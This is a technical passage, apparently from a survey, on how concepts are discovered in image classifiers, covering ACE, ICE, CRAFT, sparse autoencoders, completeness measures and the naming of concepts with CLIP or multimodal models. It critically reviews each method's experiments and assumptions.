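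The 43% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20%. They also used a different network and only ten classes, so the drop from 99% doesn't mean that the original result was wrong. People can easily tell ACE's clusters from an obvious intruder, but have much more trouble telling them from one another. One reason, which Ghorbani and colleagues had noticed, is that ACE sometimes returns near-duplicates, such as separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with similarly high scores.

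### What the classifier recognised

To test the concepts' importance, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 new images from the same 100 classes, cut them up and assigned each piece to the nearest concept. They then added or removed concepts in order of their TCAV scores. Adding only the top five concepts recovered about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

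This is better evidence that the classifier uses the concepts than a TCAV score is, because the researchers changed the images. But they measured how much they removed by the number of concepts, not by the area those concepts covered. If high-scoring concepts tend to cover the object and low-scoring ones the background, removing five high-scoring concepts may erase most of the object, which would make almost any classifier fail.

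Grobrügge and colleagues did account for area by plotting accuracy against the share of pixels hidden. ACE's ranking was close to random when they started from a hidden image and revealed one concept at a time. Part of the gap between ACE and the two rival methods may arise because the rivals ranked concepts separately for each image, while ACE has one ranking per class. *FACE* (2025), which introduces another competing method, also reports that ACE scored substantially lower on such tests than methods that replaced segmentation with factorisation.

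In one experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues made 100 images per class by placing pieces of the class's four top concepts at random on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 classes, including zebra, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be correct 0.1% of the time, though the paper mistakenly gives 0.001%.

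The network therefore often doesn't need the parts to be arranged sensibly. Scattered zebra skin is enough for "zebra", and scattered pieces that include jerseys are enough for "basketball". The experiment shows that the four concepts together are sufficient in these classes, but not which of them led to the predictions or whether any of them is necessary. Some pieces may also contain a whole object, because the coarsest segmentation should capture objects.

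### What each step assumes

Cutting an image into superpixels assumes that a concept occupies a connected patch. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that more abstract concepts are difficult to extract this way. For example, the number of wheels on a vehicle, the symmetry of a face and the overall lighting of a scene don't fit into a single superpixel.

Even a concept with a definite location can be lost, because superpixels follow edges. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) focuses on industrial inspection, where the defect may be the edge or bend itself. Cutting along the edge separates it from its surroundings.

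Padding and resizing rely on the network responding to an enlarged fragment on grey much as it would to the same fragment in a photograph. Grey may not be neutral, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) lists the bias from this fill-in value among ACE's weaknesses. The stitched images suggest that Inception-V3 can recognise some classes from fragments on an empty background, but they don't show that its activations at the chosen layer stay the same.

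Resizing also removes information about scale, which helps ACE put car windows of different sizes in the same cluster. In metal casting, however, a hole may be normal if it is small but a defect if it is large. Posada-Moreno and colleagues avoid resizing by cutting square patches and repeating each patch like a tile until it fills the image.

Clustering assumes that pieces with similar activations also look similar to people. Ghorbani and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that distances in the late layers of large ImageNet classifiers match human judgements of similarity. That evidence may not apply to other networks. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) tested ACE on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and QuickDraw, a set of sketches. In the CIFAR-10 examples, clusters mixed background with unrelated parts of objects. The cutting step also failed on the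 sketches, often returning empty space or a large chunk of the drawing.

Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, applied ACE to classifiers of skin-tissue images. They inspected the clusters and their scores and found that ACE could reveal biases they had planted in the training data, though some of the clusters were less intuitive than those from everyday photographs.

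An incoherent cluster is hard to interpret. The segmentation may have failed, k-means may have grouped unrelated pieces, or the network may treat two things that people consider different as similar. Only the last would be a discovery about the network. Ghorbani and colleagues report that incoherent clusters never reached the top five in their 100 classes. This is reassuring for Inception-V3, but it is weak evidence about networks whose distances match human judgments of similarity less closely.

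### Where the human choices went

ACE does remove one important choice, since nobody has to name the concept in advance. Most of the others remain as settings.

| Choice | TCAV | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Which concepts to test | The user names them | The clusters, which depend on how finely the software cuts the images |
| Which examples represent a concept | The user collects them | The 40 pieces nearest to a cluster's centre |
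| How many concepts there are | As many as the user thinks of | 25 clusters before filtering |
| What counts as similar | The user's judgement | Distance between activations at a chosen layer |
| Which concepts are too rare to consider | The user's judgement | Minimum numbers of photographs and pieces |
| What to call the concept | The user decides beforehand | The user decides afterwards |

The choice of layer matters more in ACE than in TCAV, because changing the layer in TCAV gives a new score for the same concept set, while in ACE it may produce different concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers and chose the one that seemed to best balance grouping textures and grouping objects.

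They also tried three clustering algorithms. One typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which they then had to merge, and they preferred the results from k-means with 25 clusters. K-means returns however many clusters the user asks for, whether the photographs contain five recurring patterns or a hundred.

*ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses an earlier layer and ten clusters by default and lets the user change both. The CIFAR-10 and QuickDraw experiments used 12 clusters. Sauter and colleagues found their number by trial and error, which requires someone to decide when the clusters look right and so brings back the human expectations that ACE was supposed to avoid.

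The reviewer who criticised the three criteria also disputed that automatic extraction could remove the need for people, arguing that nobody can use bad concepts to debug a model. A more defensible claim is that ACE suggests candidate concepts for a person to check.

### TCAV's baseline problem returns

After ACE clusters the image pieces, the rest of the procedure is supervised. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, describe the clusters as a source of pseudo-labels, which a linear classifier can use as it would human labels. ACE's scores therefore have the same weaknesses as other TCAV scores, including that a meaningless concept can pass the t-test.

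Ranking clusters by score can also make meaningless ones look important. If 25 meaningless clusters had independent scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest score would average 25/26, or 0.96, and the fifth highest 21/26, or 0.81. The researcher should therefore compare the best cluster with the best of 25 random groups, not with a single one.

The random images also look different from the clusters. Users of *ACE*, a public copy of the code, supply folders of whole, randomly selected photographs as negatives, while the concept examples are resized fragments. Posada-Moreno and colleagues warn that such a comparison may measure the effect of resizing and padding instead of the concept.

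For example, suppose a layer has two activations, the first representing cracks in concrete and the second the grey area around them, and the gradient of the "cracked" score is (0.5, −1).

| Negative set | Average of crack pieces | Average of negatives | CAV | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | −0.35 | 0 |
| Random pieces with the same surround | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |

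Cracks raise the class score in this network, but comparing the pieces with whole photographs gives cracks a TCAV score of 0, the lowest possible. If the grey surround raised the class score, even pieces of plain concrete could get a TCAV score of 1.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues observed something similar in a real network that distinguished cracked from intact concrete with 99.9% accuracy. Cracks were the only significant feature of the cracked images, so a sound method should have ranked them highly. In three example runs, about 20% of ACE's concepts contained cracks, but most of these scored close to 0, and no concept scored above 0.61. In each of two runs, SPACE found a single concept, a crack, with a score of 1.

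SPACE makes its random concepts from patches of other classes and tiles them the same way as the real ones. But it also changes the cutting, selection and clustering, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement comes from better negatives. The researchers also calculated the scores just before the softmax step, where a single CAV can score only 0 or 1, so SPACE's perfect scores are less impressive than they look, though they at least have the expected sign.

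For ACE, matching the padding still wouldn't be enough, because all the pieces in a cluster come from one class and the random photographs come from many. A tyre cut from a police-van photograph may include traces of the van's paint or the street, which could raise the "police van" score even if the tyres themselves had no effect. A stricter baseline would use random groups of 40 pieces from the same 50 photographs, padded and resized the same way. If those groups scored as high as the tyre cluster, the score would be evidence that the pieces came from police-van photographs, but not that tyres mattered.

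## Discovering concepts by factorising activations

ACE assigns each piece of a photograph to exactly one cluster, so a piece that shows a wheel on asphalt counts as either wheel or asphalt. Later discovery methods let it count as partly both. They look for a set of directions in activation space and describe each image as a weighted sum of those directions. The set is called a dictionary, and finding it is called dictionary learning.

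### Weighted sums instead of clusters

Suppose a table $A$ has one row for each image or image piece and one column for each activation. Dictionary learning approximates it with the product of two smaller tables:

$$A \approx U W^\top$$

Each column of $W$ is a direction and a candidate concept. Each row of $U$ lists how much of each direction one image contains. In non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), $U$ and $W$ cannot contain negative numbers, so concepts can add up but cannot cancel out.

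Here is a case with three images and three activations:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\2&4&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The directions are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The weights for the three images are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3), so the second image contains twice as much of the direction (1, 2, 0) as the first. K-means with two clusters would replace both of those images with their average, (1.5, 3, 0), and lose the difference. The factorisation gives a new image with activations (1, 2, 3) the weights (1, 3). K-means would assign it to the cluster at (0, 0, 3), which leaves out the first concept.

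### How much accuracy the concepts preserve

A method can rank its concepts correctly and still miss most of what the classifier uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score, which measures how much of the classifier's accuracy survives when it has to work from the concepts alone:

1. Replace a layer's activations with concept scores, which measure how closely each part of the image aligns with each concept direction. Scores below a threshold become zero.
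2. Train a small network $g$ to rebuild the activations from these scores.
3. Feed the rebuilt activations to the rest of the classifier, $h$, and measure its accuracy.

$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\left[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v(x)))\right] - a_r}{P\left[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\right] - a_r}$$

Here $f$ is the original classifier, $v(x)$ the concept scores, $y$ the correct label and $a_r$ the accuracy of random guessing. "Sup" means the best result that any $g$ can achieve. If a classifier is 90% accurate on 50 equally common classes, and the best $g$ gives 80% accuracy from the concept scores, completeness is (0.80 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 0.89.

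An example from the same paper shows why concepts need to be tested as a set. Suppose an image belongs to a class if it contains a circle or a square but not both, and each shape appears independently in half of all images. Knowing only whether an image contains a circle doesn't help predict its class, so "circle" alone has a completeness of 0, while the pair scores 1. TCAV can miss both shapes because adding either one raises the class score when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present, so each would have a TCAV score of about 0.5.

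High completeness doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. If thresholding removed no information, 512 random directions in a layer with 512 channels would usually preserve all of it, so a suitable $g$ could rebuild the activations. The formula also measures accuracy against the correct labels rather than agreement with the original classifier, so a set of concepts could score 1 even if it led to mistakes on different images from the ones the classifier gets wrong.

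To discover concepts, Yeh and colleagues train the directions and $g$ together to keep the predictions accurate. Two extra terms in the training objective pull each direction towards its most similar image patches and push the directions apart. They tested this on artificial images with 15 possible shapes, only five of which affected the labels. For each of five discovered directions, participants looked at the closest patches and named the shape they had in common. Participants found all five relevant shapes with the new method, compared with an average of 3.8 with k-means and 3.0 with ACE. Only eight people judged each method. The new method also had an advantage because it was optimised to predict the labels, which the other ten shapes didn't affect.

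#### Dividing the credit

ConceptSHAP, from the same paper, divides the completeness score among the concepts. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. For $m$ concepts, concept $i$ receives

$$s_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\left[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\right]$$

This is the average increase in completeness from adding concept $i$, taken over every order in which the concepts could be added one at a time. Suppose "wheel" alone has a completeness of 0.6, "road" alone has 0.4, and the pair has 0.8. "Wheel" adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes after "road", so its score is 0.5. The score for "road" is 0.3, and the two scores sum to the pair's completeness of 0.8.

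If a discovery method finds "wheel" twice, the concept's importance is split equally between the two copies. When Yeh and colleagues explained a classifier of 50 kinds of animal, they removed near-duplicates, which reduced 70 concepts to 53. Their method searches all classes together, so it can find concepts that several classes share. For example, one that looked like grass was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

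A concept's share of completeness (its ConceptSHAP value) can also differ from its effect on the output. In a classifier of film reviews, four concepts together had a completeness of 0.97. When Yeh and colleagues added phrases typical of one negative concept to the reviews, the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.10. Phrases typical of another negative concept lowered it only to 0.36, yet that concept had the higher ConceptSHAP value, 0.31 against 0.28. Yeh and colleagues suggest that this second concept helps the classifier with mildly negative reviews.

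### Factorising the grid itself

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduced ICE in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. The method makes each cell of the classifier's last activation grid a row of $A$, so a photograph in ResNet-50 supplies 49 rows of 2,048 activations each. ICE doesn't cut up photographs, so it doesn't need the grey padding that ACE does. Mapping a concept's weights across the grid shows where the concept appears.

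The method is invertible in the sense that multiplying the two tables gives approximate activations, which the rest of the classifier can process. After ResNet-50's last block, only averaging and a linear layer remain, so the class score splits into a sum:

$$h_k(x) = \sum_j \bar{u}_j\,(p_j \cdot w_k) + r + b_k$$

Here $\bar{u}_j$ is the average weight of concept $j$ over the grid, $p_j$ is its direction, $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the linear layer's weights and constant for class $k$, and $r$ is the contribution of everything the factorisation did not reconstruct. With the two directions from the small example and class weights of (0.5, 0.25, −1), one unit of (1, 2, 0) adds 1 to the score and one unit of (0, 0, 1) subtracts 1. A TCAV score at this layer can only be 0 or 1, whereas ICE gives the size of each concept's contribution for individual images.

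Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with k-means and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They replaced the activations with each method's reconstructions and checked whether the predicted class stayed the same. PCA preserved the most predictions, NMF came close, and k-means did worst. With 30 or more concepts, the classifier lost 2 to 5% of its accuracy under PCA and NMF, although the test considered only the top five classes as candidates.

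They then gave 157 people the five-way matching task that Grobrügge and colleagues later used for ACE, where guessing gives 20%.

| Classifier and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74% | 66% | 38% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 63% | 45% | 40% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81% | 79% | 57% |

PCA preserved the predictions best, but people found its concepts the hardest to recognise. It allows negative weights, so one of its directions can stand for something like "more mouth and less eye", which is compact but difficult to picture. Participants often didn't notice the difficulty. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they reported 78% confidence with both PCA and NMF. The evidence that NMF beats k-means is weaker, since the difference was statistically significant only for Inception-V3.

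### CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) keeps NMF but returns to image pieces, using rectangular crops enlarged to the full input size. Many classifiers are trained on such crops, so these may be closer to the training data than a fragment on a grey background. *CRAFT* also selects images by predicted class rather than correct label, so that the concepts can help explain mistakes. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski trousers, both common in pictures of people with shovels.

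CRAFT averages each crop's activations over all positions before factorising them. Fel and colleagues present this as an improvement on ICE, which they say treats grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This criticism doesn't seem to fit ICE as Zhang and colleagues describe it. ICE puts the cells from all positions into one table, so a single direction can represent grass anywhere in the picture.

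#### Going back to an earlier layer

Late layers tend to merge different features that indicate the same class, so a concept found there can be an unintelligible mixture. CRAFT splits such a concept into several sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorising their activations from an earlier layer.

To test whether the sub-concepts were easier to understand, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops and asked them to find the one that came from a different concept in the same class. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time for concepts and 75% for sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. For 37 other people, accuracy rose from 61% to 67%, which was just statistically significant. When participants saw a crop and chose which group it fitted better, about three quarters chose the sub-concept over its parent. But a narrower group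 will nearly always look more like its own members, so that result is weak evidence that the split is meaningful.

#### Importance as variance

CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score with the total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis. The software multiplies each concept's weight by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the class score $Y$. It repeats this many times and calculates

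$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\operatorname{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the other concepts' multipliers. The index is the share of the score's variance that would remain, on average, if everything except concept $i$ stayed fixed. If $Y = 3M_1 + M_2$, the two concepts have indices of 0.9 and 0.1, whereas both would have a TCAV score of 1. The multipliers also remove concepts partly or completely, so the index reflects larger changes than a derivative does. However, it has no sign. With $Y = 3M_1 - M_2$ the indices would be the same, although one concept now counts against the class.

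Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, and the class score fell faster when they ranked the concepts by Sobol indices than by TCAV scores. The test somewhat favours Sobol indices, because it removes a concept by setting its weight to zero, which is an extreme case of the changes used to calculate the indices.

#### Whether the explanations help people

The main human experiment tested whether explanations help people predict what a classifier will do with new images. Participants studied examples with one kind of explanation, or with none, and then made predictions in three sessions. The table shows their average accuracy.

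| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Best saliency method | 82% | 85% | 60% |
| ACE | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| CRAFT, with maps of each concept | 94% | 86% | 52% |

CRAFT clearly helped participants discover the bias in the husky and wolf classifier, which is better evidence of usefulness than showing that people can tell concepts apart. For leaves, however, it did hardly better than the best saliency method, and for foxes, people did worse with concepts than with no explanation. The fox examples came from a benchmark scenario on complex failures, so concepts helped least where the classifier's mistakes were hardest to understand.

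### One problem with different constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that these methods all solve the same problem. They minimise the squared difference between the activations and their reconstruction,

$$\min_{U,W} \lVert A - UW^\top \rVert_F^2,$$

and differ in what they allow $U$ and $W$ to be. The measurements in the table are averages over ten ImageNet classes for ResNet-50.

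| Technique | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Share of weights equal to zero | Change between subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | Each image uses one direction, with a weight of 1 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| PCA | Directions are at right angles | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A network computes the weights, and few are nonzero | – | – | – |

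NMF reconstructs activations a little less accurately than PCA but finds much more stable directions, and Fel and colleagues recommend it as a compromise. Later papers, including some of Fel's own, classify ICE as a PCA method, although Zhang and colleagues tested both techniques for ICE and preferred NMF.

The same paper treats importance as a separate step. Once an image has concept weights, any method that scores pixels can score concepts instead. When the rest of the network is linear, the class score is a constant plus a sum of terms $u_i g_i$, where $u_i$ is the amount of concept $i$ and $g_i$ is its effect per unit. Removing a concept lowers the score by $u_i g_i$, so ranking concepts by this product gives the best possible order of removal. Ranking by the gradient $g_i$ alone ignores the amount, so it would place a concept with an effect of 3 and an amount of 1 above one with an effect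 of 1 and an amount of 5, although removing the first lowers the score by 3 and removing the second lowers it by 5.

A concept's importance can then vary between images of the same class, which a single score for the whole class would not show. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the top concept in 90% of images. Images whose top concept was a pile of round yellow objects were classified correctly only 40% of the time.

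### Sparse autoencoders

ICE and CRAFT usually build a separate dictionary of perhaps ten or twenty directions for each class. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from the activations of a whole dataset. It is a small network with two parts, and Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, write the standard version in this way:

$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

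The encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into weights $z$, and ReLU sets every negative weight to zero. The decoder multiplies the weights by the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which are the dictionary, and adds them up to give the reconstruction $\hat{a}$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{a} - a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The reconstruction loss on the left falls as the reconstruction becomes more accurate, and the sparsity penalty on the right grows with the total weight. Using a direction therefore lowers the overall loss only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than it increases the penalty. The SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving all the weights and doubling the length of the directions. Training procedures prevent this by fixing each direction's length at 1 or by including the length in the penalty. A popular variant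 called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest weights.

An SAE's dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has dimensions. This fits the hypothesis that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, with only a few present in any one image. SAEs also work on layers with negative activations, where ordinary NMF is unsuitable, and they train in small batches like other neural networks.

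### Two runs, two dictionaries

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on four large vision models, including DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. For a given number of nonzero weights, the SAEs reconstructed activations better than two variants of NMF did. But retraining the same SAE on the same data from a different random starting point could give a very different dictionary. In one pair of runs, one dictionary's second most important concept for "rabbit" had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with its best match in the other dictionary.

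To measure this, they pair every direction $d_i$ in one dictionary with a different direction in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible:

$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Identical dictionaries score 1. TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 scored around 0.5 over four runs. This is above chance, because in a space of 768 dimensions a random direction's closest match among several thousand others has a similarity of only about 0.15.

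Fel and colleagues take an average of 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts reappear and half are new. The same average would result if every direction reappeared 60 degrees from its original position. That would be worse, because no concept would survive intact. Evidence from language models favours a version of their interpretation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a large stable group of directions and an unstable group that more training did not remove.

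As a solution, Fel and colleagues propose the Archetypal SAE, which requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. This keeps directions out of parts of the space that contain no data. A relaxed version permits small deviations. They report that this makes SAEs about as stable as the older techniques without worsening reconstruction.

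Brzozowski and Chung dispute the reason for this stability, attributing it to starting every run at the same k-means cluster centres and citing their own concurrent work as evidence. If they are right, the agreement between runs is not evidence that the data favour that dictionary. Giving each run different starting centres would distinguish the two explanations.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) attributes the inconsistency between runs to the encoder instead. The encoder computes only approximate weights in a single pass, and using these to update the dictionary may make different runs diverge. The proposed method computes the weights for each sample separately before every update, and the paper reports more consistent dictionaries for both vision and language models.

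Two researchers need a stable method to reach the same explanation of a network, but stability doesn't make the explanation correct, since a program that always returned the same random dictionary would have a stability score of 1.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't settle the choice

Runs can disagree because many dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well. For any invertible matrix $R$,

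$$UW^\top = (UR)(R^{-1}W^\top),$$

so a method can change the directions and adjust the weights to compensate. Constraints such as non-negativity rule out many of these alternatives but often not all. Fel, Picard and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT's factorisation is generally not unique either.

Suppose a layer has two activations, one for wheels and one for road, and that two photographs have the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both of these dictionaries reconstruct them perfectly without negative numbers:

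| Directions | Weights for the photographs | Total weight, with directions of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 6 |
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 4.5 |

One dictionary separates wheels from road, and the other contains two mixtures of them. An SAE's sparsity penalty would favour the mixtures, because each photograph then needs only one direction. Adding some photographs that show only wheels and others that show only road would help, because the mixtures could not reconstruct them without negative weights.

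The choice of dictionary affects the explanation as well as the reconstruction. If the class score depends only on wheels, then in the dictionary with separate directions for wheels and road, the road direction has no effect on the class score. In the other dictionary, both directions raise the class score and have a TCAV score of 1, including the one that is mostly road. A researcher who named that direction "road" would conclude that the classifier relies on roads.

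Constraining the factorisation to one solution doesn't solve the problem by itself. PCA has one best solution for a given set of activations, as long as no two directions explain the same amount of variation. But in the comparison above, its concepts changed the most between subsets of the data and were the least recognisable.

### Labelled and discovered concepts as cones

Human labels could help to choose among dictionaries. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, argue that supervised and unsupervised methods both learn a dictionary and differ only in how they choose it. A concept bottleneck model learns one direction for each labelled concept, and an SAE learns directions that reconstruct the activations sparsely. In both cases the weights can't be negative. Everything that a dictionary with directions $d_1, \dots, d_c$ can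 express therefore lies in its concept cone:

$$C_D = \{\alpha_1 d_1 + \dots + \alpha_c d_c : \alpha_i \geq 0\}$$

The cone of (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) contains (1, 2, 3) but not (1, 0, 0). A set of CAVs is also a dictionary in this sense, and one type of bottleneck model uses directions fitted to labelled datasets such as Broden. Rocchi and colleagues reason that if an SAE has found the concepts people recognise, its cone should contain or nearly contain the labelled directions, and building each one should take only a few SAE directions.

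They tested this with several measures. Coverage is the share of the labelled directions' squared length that sparse, non-negative combinations of SAE directions can reproduce. $R^2$ measures how well a linear formula predicts the labelled concepts' scores from the SAE's weights, where 1 is perfect. They compared trained TopK SAEs with untrained ones whose directions were random.

| Network and images | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | $R^2$, trained | $R^2$, random |
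|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| DINOv2, birds | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Coverage is the most direct test of their hypothesis, and random dictionaries score highest on it every time. Rocchi and colleagues explain that random cones inflate the measure. The dictionaries had twice as many directions as the layer has dimensions, which gives an even chance that non-negative combinations of random directions reach every point in the space, so high coverage means little. Coverage also depends heavily on the type of SAE. For ResNet-50 on birds, it ranged from 0.25 for TopK to 0.73 for the standard version, with the archetypal version at 0.54.

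Low coverage may not mean much either, because a labelled direction in a bottleneck model detects a concept, while an SAE's directions rebuild activations. In the earlier example, where stripes raise only the first activation and brightness raises both, the best direction for detecting stripes was (1, −1). An SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) would represent stripes and brightness perfectly, but (1, −1) lies outside its cone, so coverage could be at most 0.5. The two methods share a geometry, but a bottleneck model never has to rebuild the activations from its concept scores, so there is no strong reason to expect one cone to contain the other.

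The $R^2$ values are better evidence that training an SAE captures something people have labelled, at least on ImageNet. For birds, random directions do nearly as well, which is expected because the measure works like a linear probe with a very large number of inputs. Neither measure shows that single SAE directions match single concepts. When Rocchi and colleagues matched each SAE direction to a labelled concept and compared the 20 most active on each image, the overlap (an F1 score, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.09 and 0.17 for trained SAEs and between 0.04 and 0.09 for random ones. The remaining directions could be real concepts missing from the labels or mixtures like those in the wheel and road example, and these measures don't show which.

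## Naming discovered concepts and finding unsuspected faults

Concept discovery is attractive mainly because it can find a property nobody thought to test, as ACE did with basketball jerseys. But discovered concepts don't come with names, so a fault can go unnoticed even when a method extracts the right direction, because someone misnames the concept or nobody examines it.

### How a direction gets its name

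The simplest way to name a direction is to look at the images that activate it most and write down what they have in common. Participants in the ACE study did this, and for one cluster some wrote "person" and others "face". Inspection is slow when an SAE has thousands of directions, and the top images can be unrepresentative. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direction for pale staining in tissue samples, which may respond most strongly to empty slides.

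Software can also use CLIP, a model with one network for images and another for text, to match a direction to words. CLIP is trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so the software can compare a direction found among the image vectors with the vectors of thousands of words.

A newer option is to use a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text. The software gives it pictures that activate the direction, usually alongside some that don't, and prompts it for a short description.

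### Discovering first and naming second

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, built a full pipeline around CLIP:

1. Train an SAE on CLIP's vectors for a large collection of photographs, without using any labels.
2. Compute CLIP's text vectors for the 20,000 most common English words, and name each SAE direction after the closest word.
3. Train a linear classifier on the SAE's weights for each new task, such as ImageNet, with a penalty that keeps most of its own weights near zero.

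For a direction $p_c$, a vocabulary $V$ and a text encoder $T$, the name is

$$s_c = \arg\max_{v \in V} \cos(p_c, T(v))$$

Suppose the direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the vocabulary contains "stripes" at (1, 0) and "fabric" at (0.6, 0.8). The similarities are 0.80 and 0.96, so the direction gets the name "fabric". If the vocabulary also had "pinstripe" at (0.8, 0.6), the direction would get that name instead, with a similarity of 1.

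Rao and colleagues build a concept bottleneck model in reverse, extracting the concepts first and then naming them from a word list. Other bottleneck models start from a list of concepts, which a language model often writes for the task, and Rao and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the network can detect them. If their own list lacks the right word for a direction, the direction is not named correctly but the classifier can still use it, whereas TCAV never produces a vector for a concept that nobody names.

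However, the concept names do not affect the calculation. Swapping the labels "spheres" and "fence" would leave every prediction the same, so the classifier's accuracy is no evidence that its explanations name the concepts correctly.

Rao and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the names. They sampled directions whose similarity to their assigned word was high, intermediate or low, and showed the images that most activated each one. Participants rated whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the name fitted it. SAE directions scored higher than CLIP's individual neurons on both questions, and directions closer to their word were more consistent. A larger vocabulary might improve some of the poor names, but it wouldn't help directions whose top images have nothing recognisable in common. Such directions were frequent in the low-similarity group.

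This way of naming also relies on CLIP's text encoder sharing a space with its image encoder. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has no text encoder, so naming its directions this way requires a translation between the classifier and CLIP. Rao and colleagues' bottleneck model explains only its own predictions, not those of a classifier that a hospital or company already uses.

### How well the names fit

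Meissen and colleagues measured the quality of names written by GPT-4.1, a multimodal model. They reason that a good description should let a reader predict which new images activate the direction. After GPT-4.1 described a direction, they showed the model up to 100 new images that activated it and 100 that didn't, and asked it to pick the ones that matched the description. They graded its picks with an F1 score, on which random answers get about 50%.

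With the best settings, SAE directions scored 67% on artificial faces, 70% on tissue samples and 71% on satellite images. The names are therefore informative, but often too broad, too narrow or wrong. The same model wrote the descriptions and judged the images, so an error it repeated in both tasks could go unnoticed.

The choice of contrasting images mattered here as well, much as the negative set matters for a CAV:

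| Contrasting images shown to the model | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 68% | 67% |
| Random images | 66% | 68% | 70% |
| Similar real images (better of two versions) | 60% | 64% | 62% |
| Generated copies without the concept | 67% | 61% | 65% |

Similar real images did worst on two of the datasets. Meissen and colleagues suggest that this is because real images that differ only in the target concept are rare. Generated copies helped with faces, where software can remove a hat or a pair of glasses, but it is unclear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water. A user with a new dataset can't know in advance which setting will work best.

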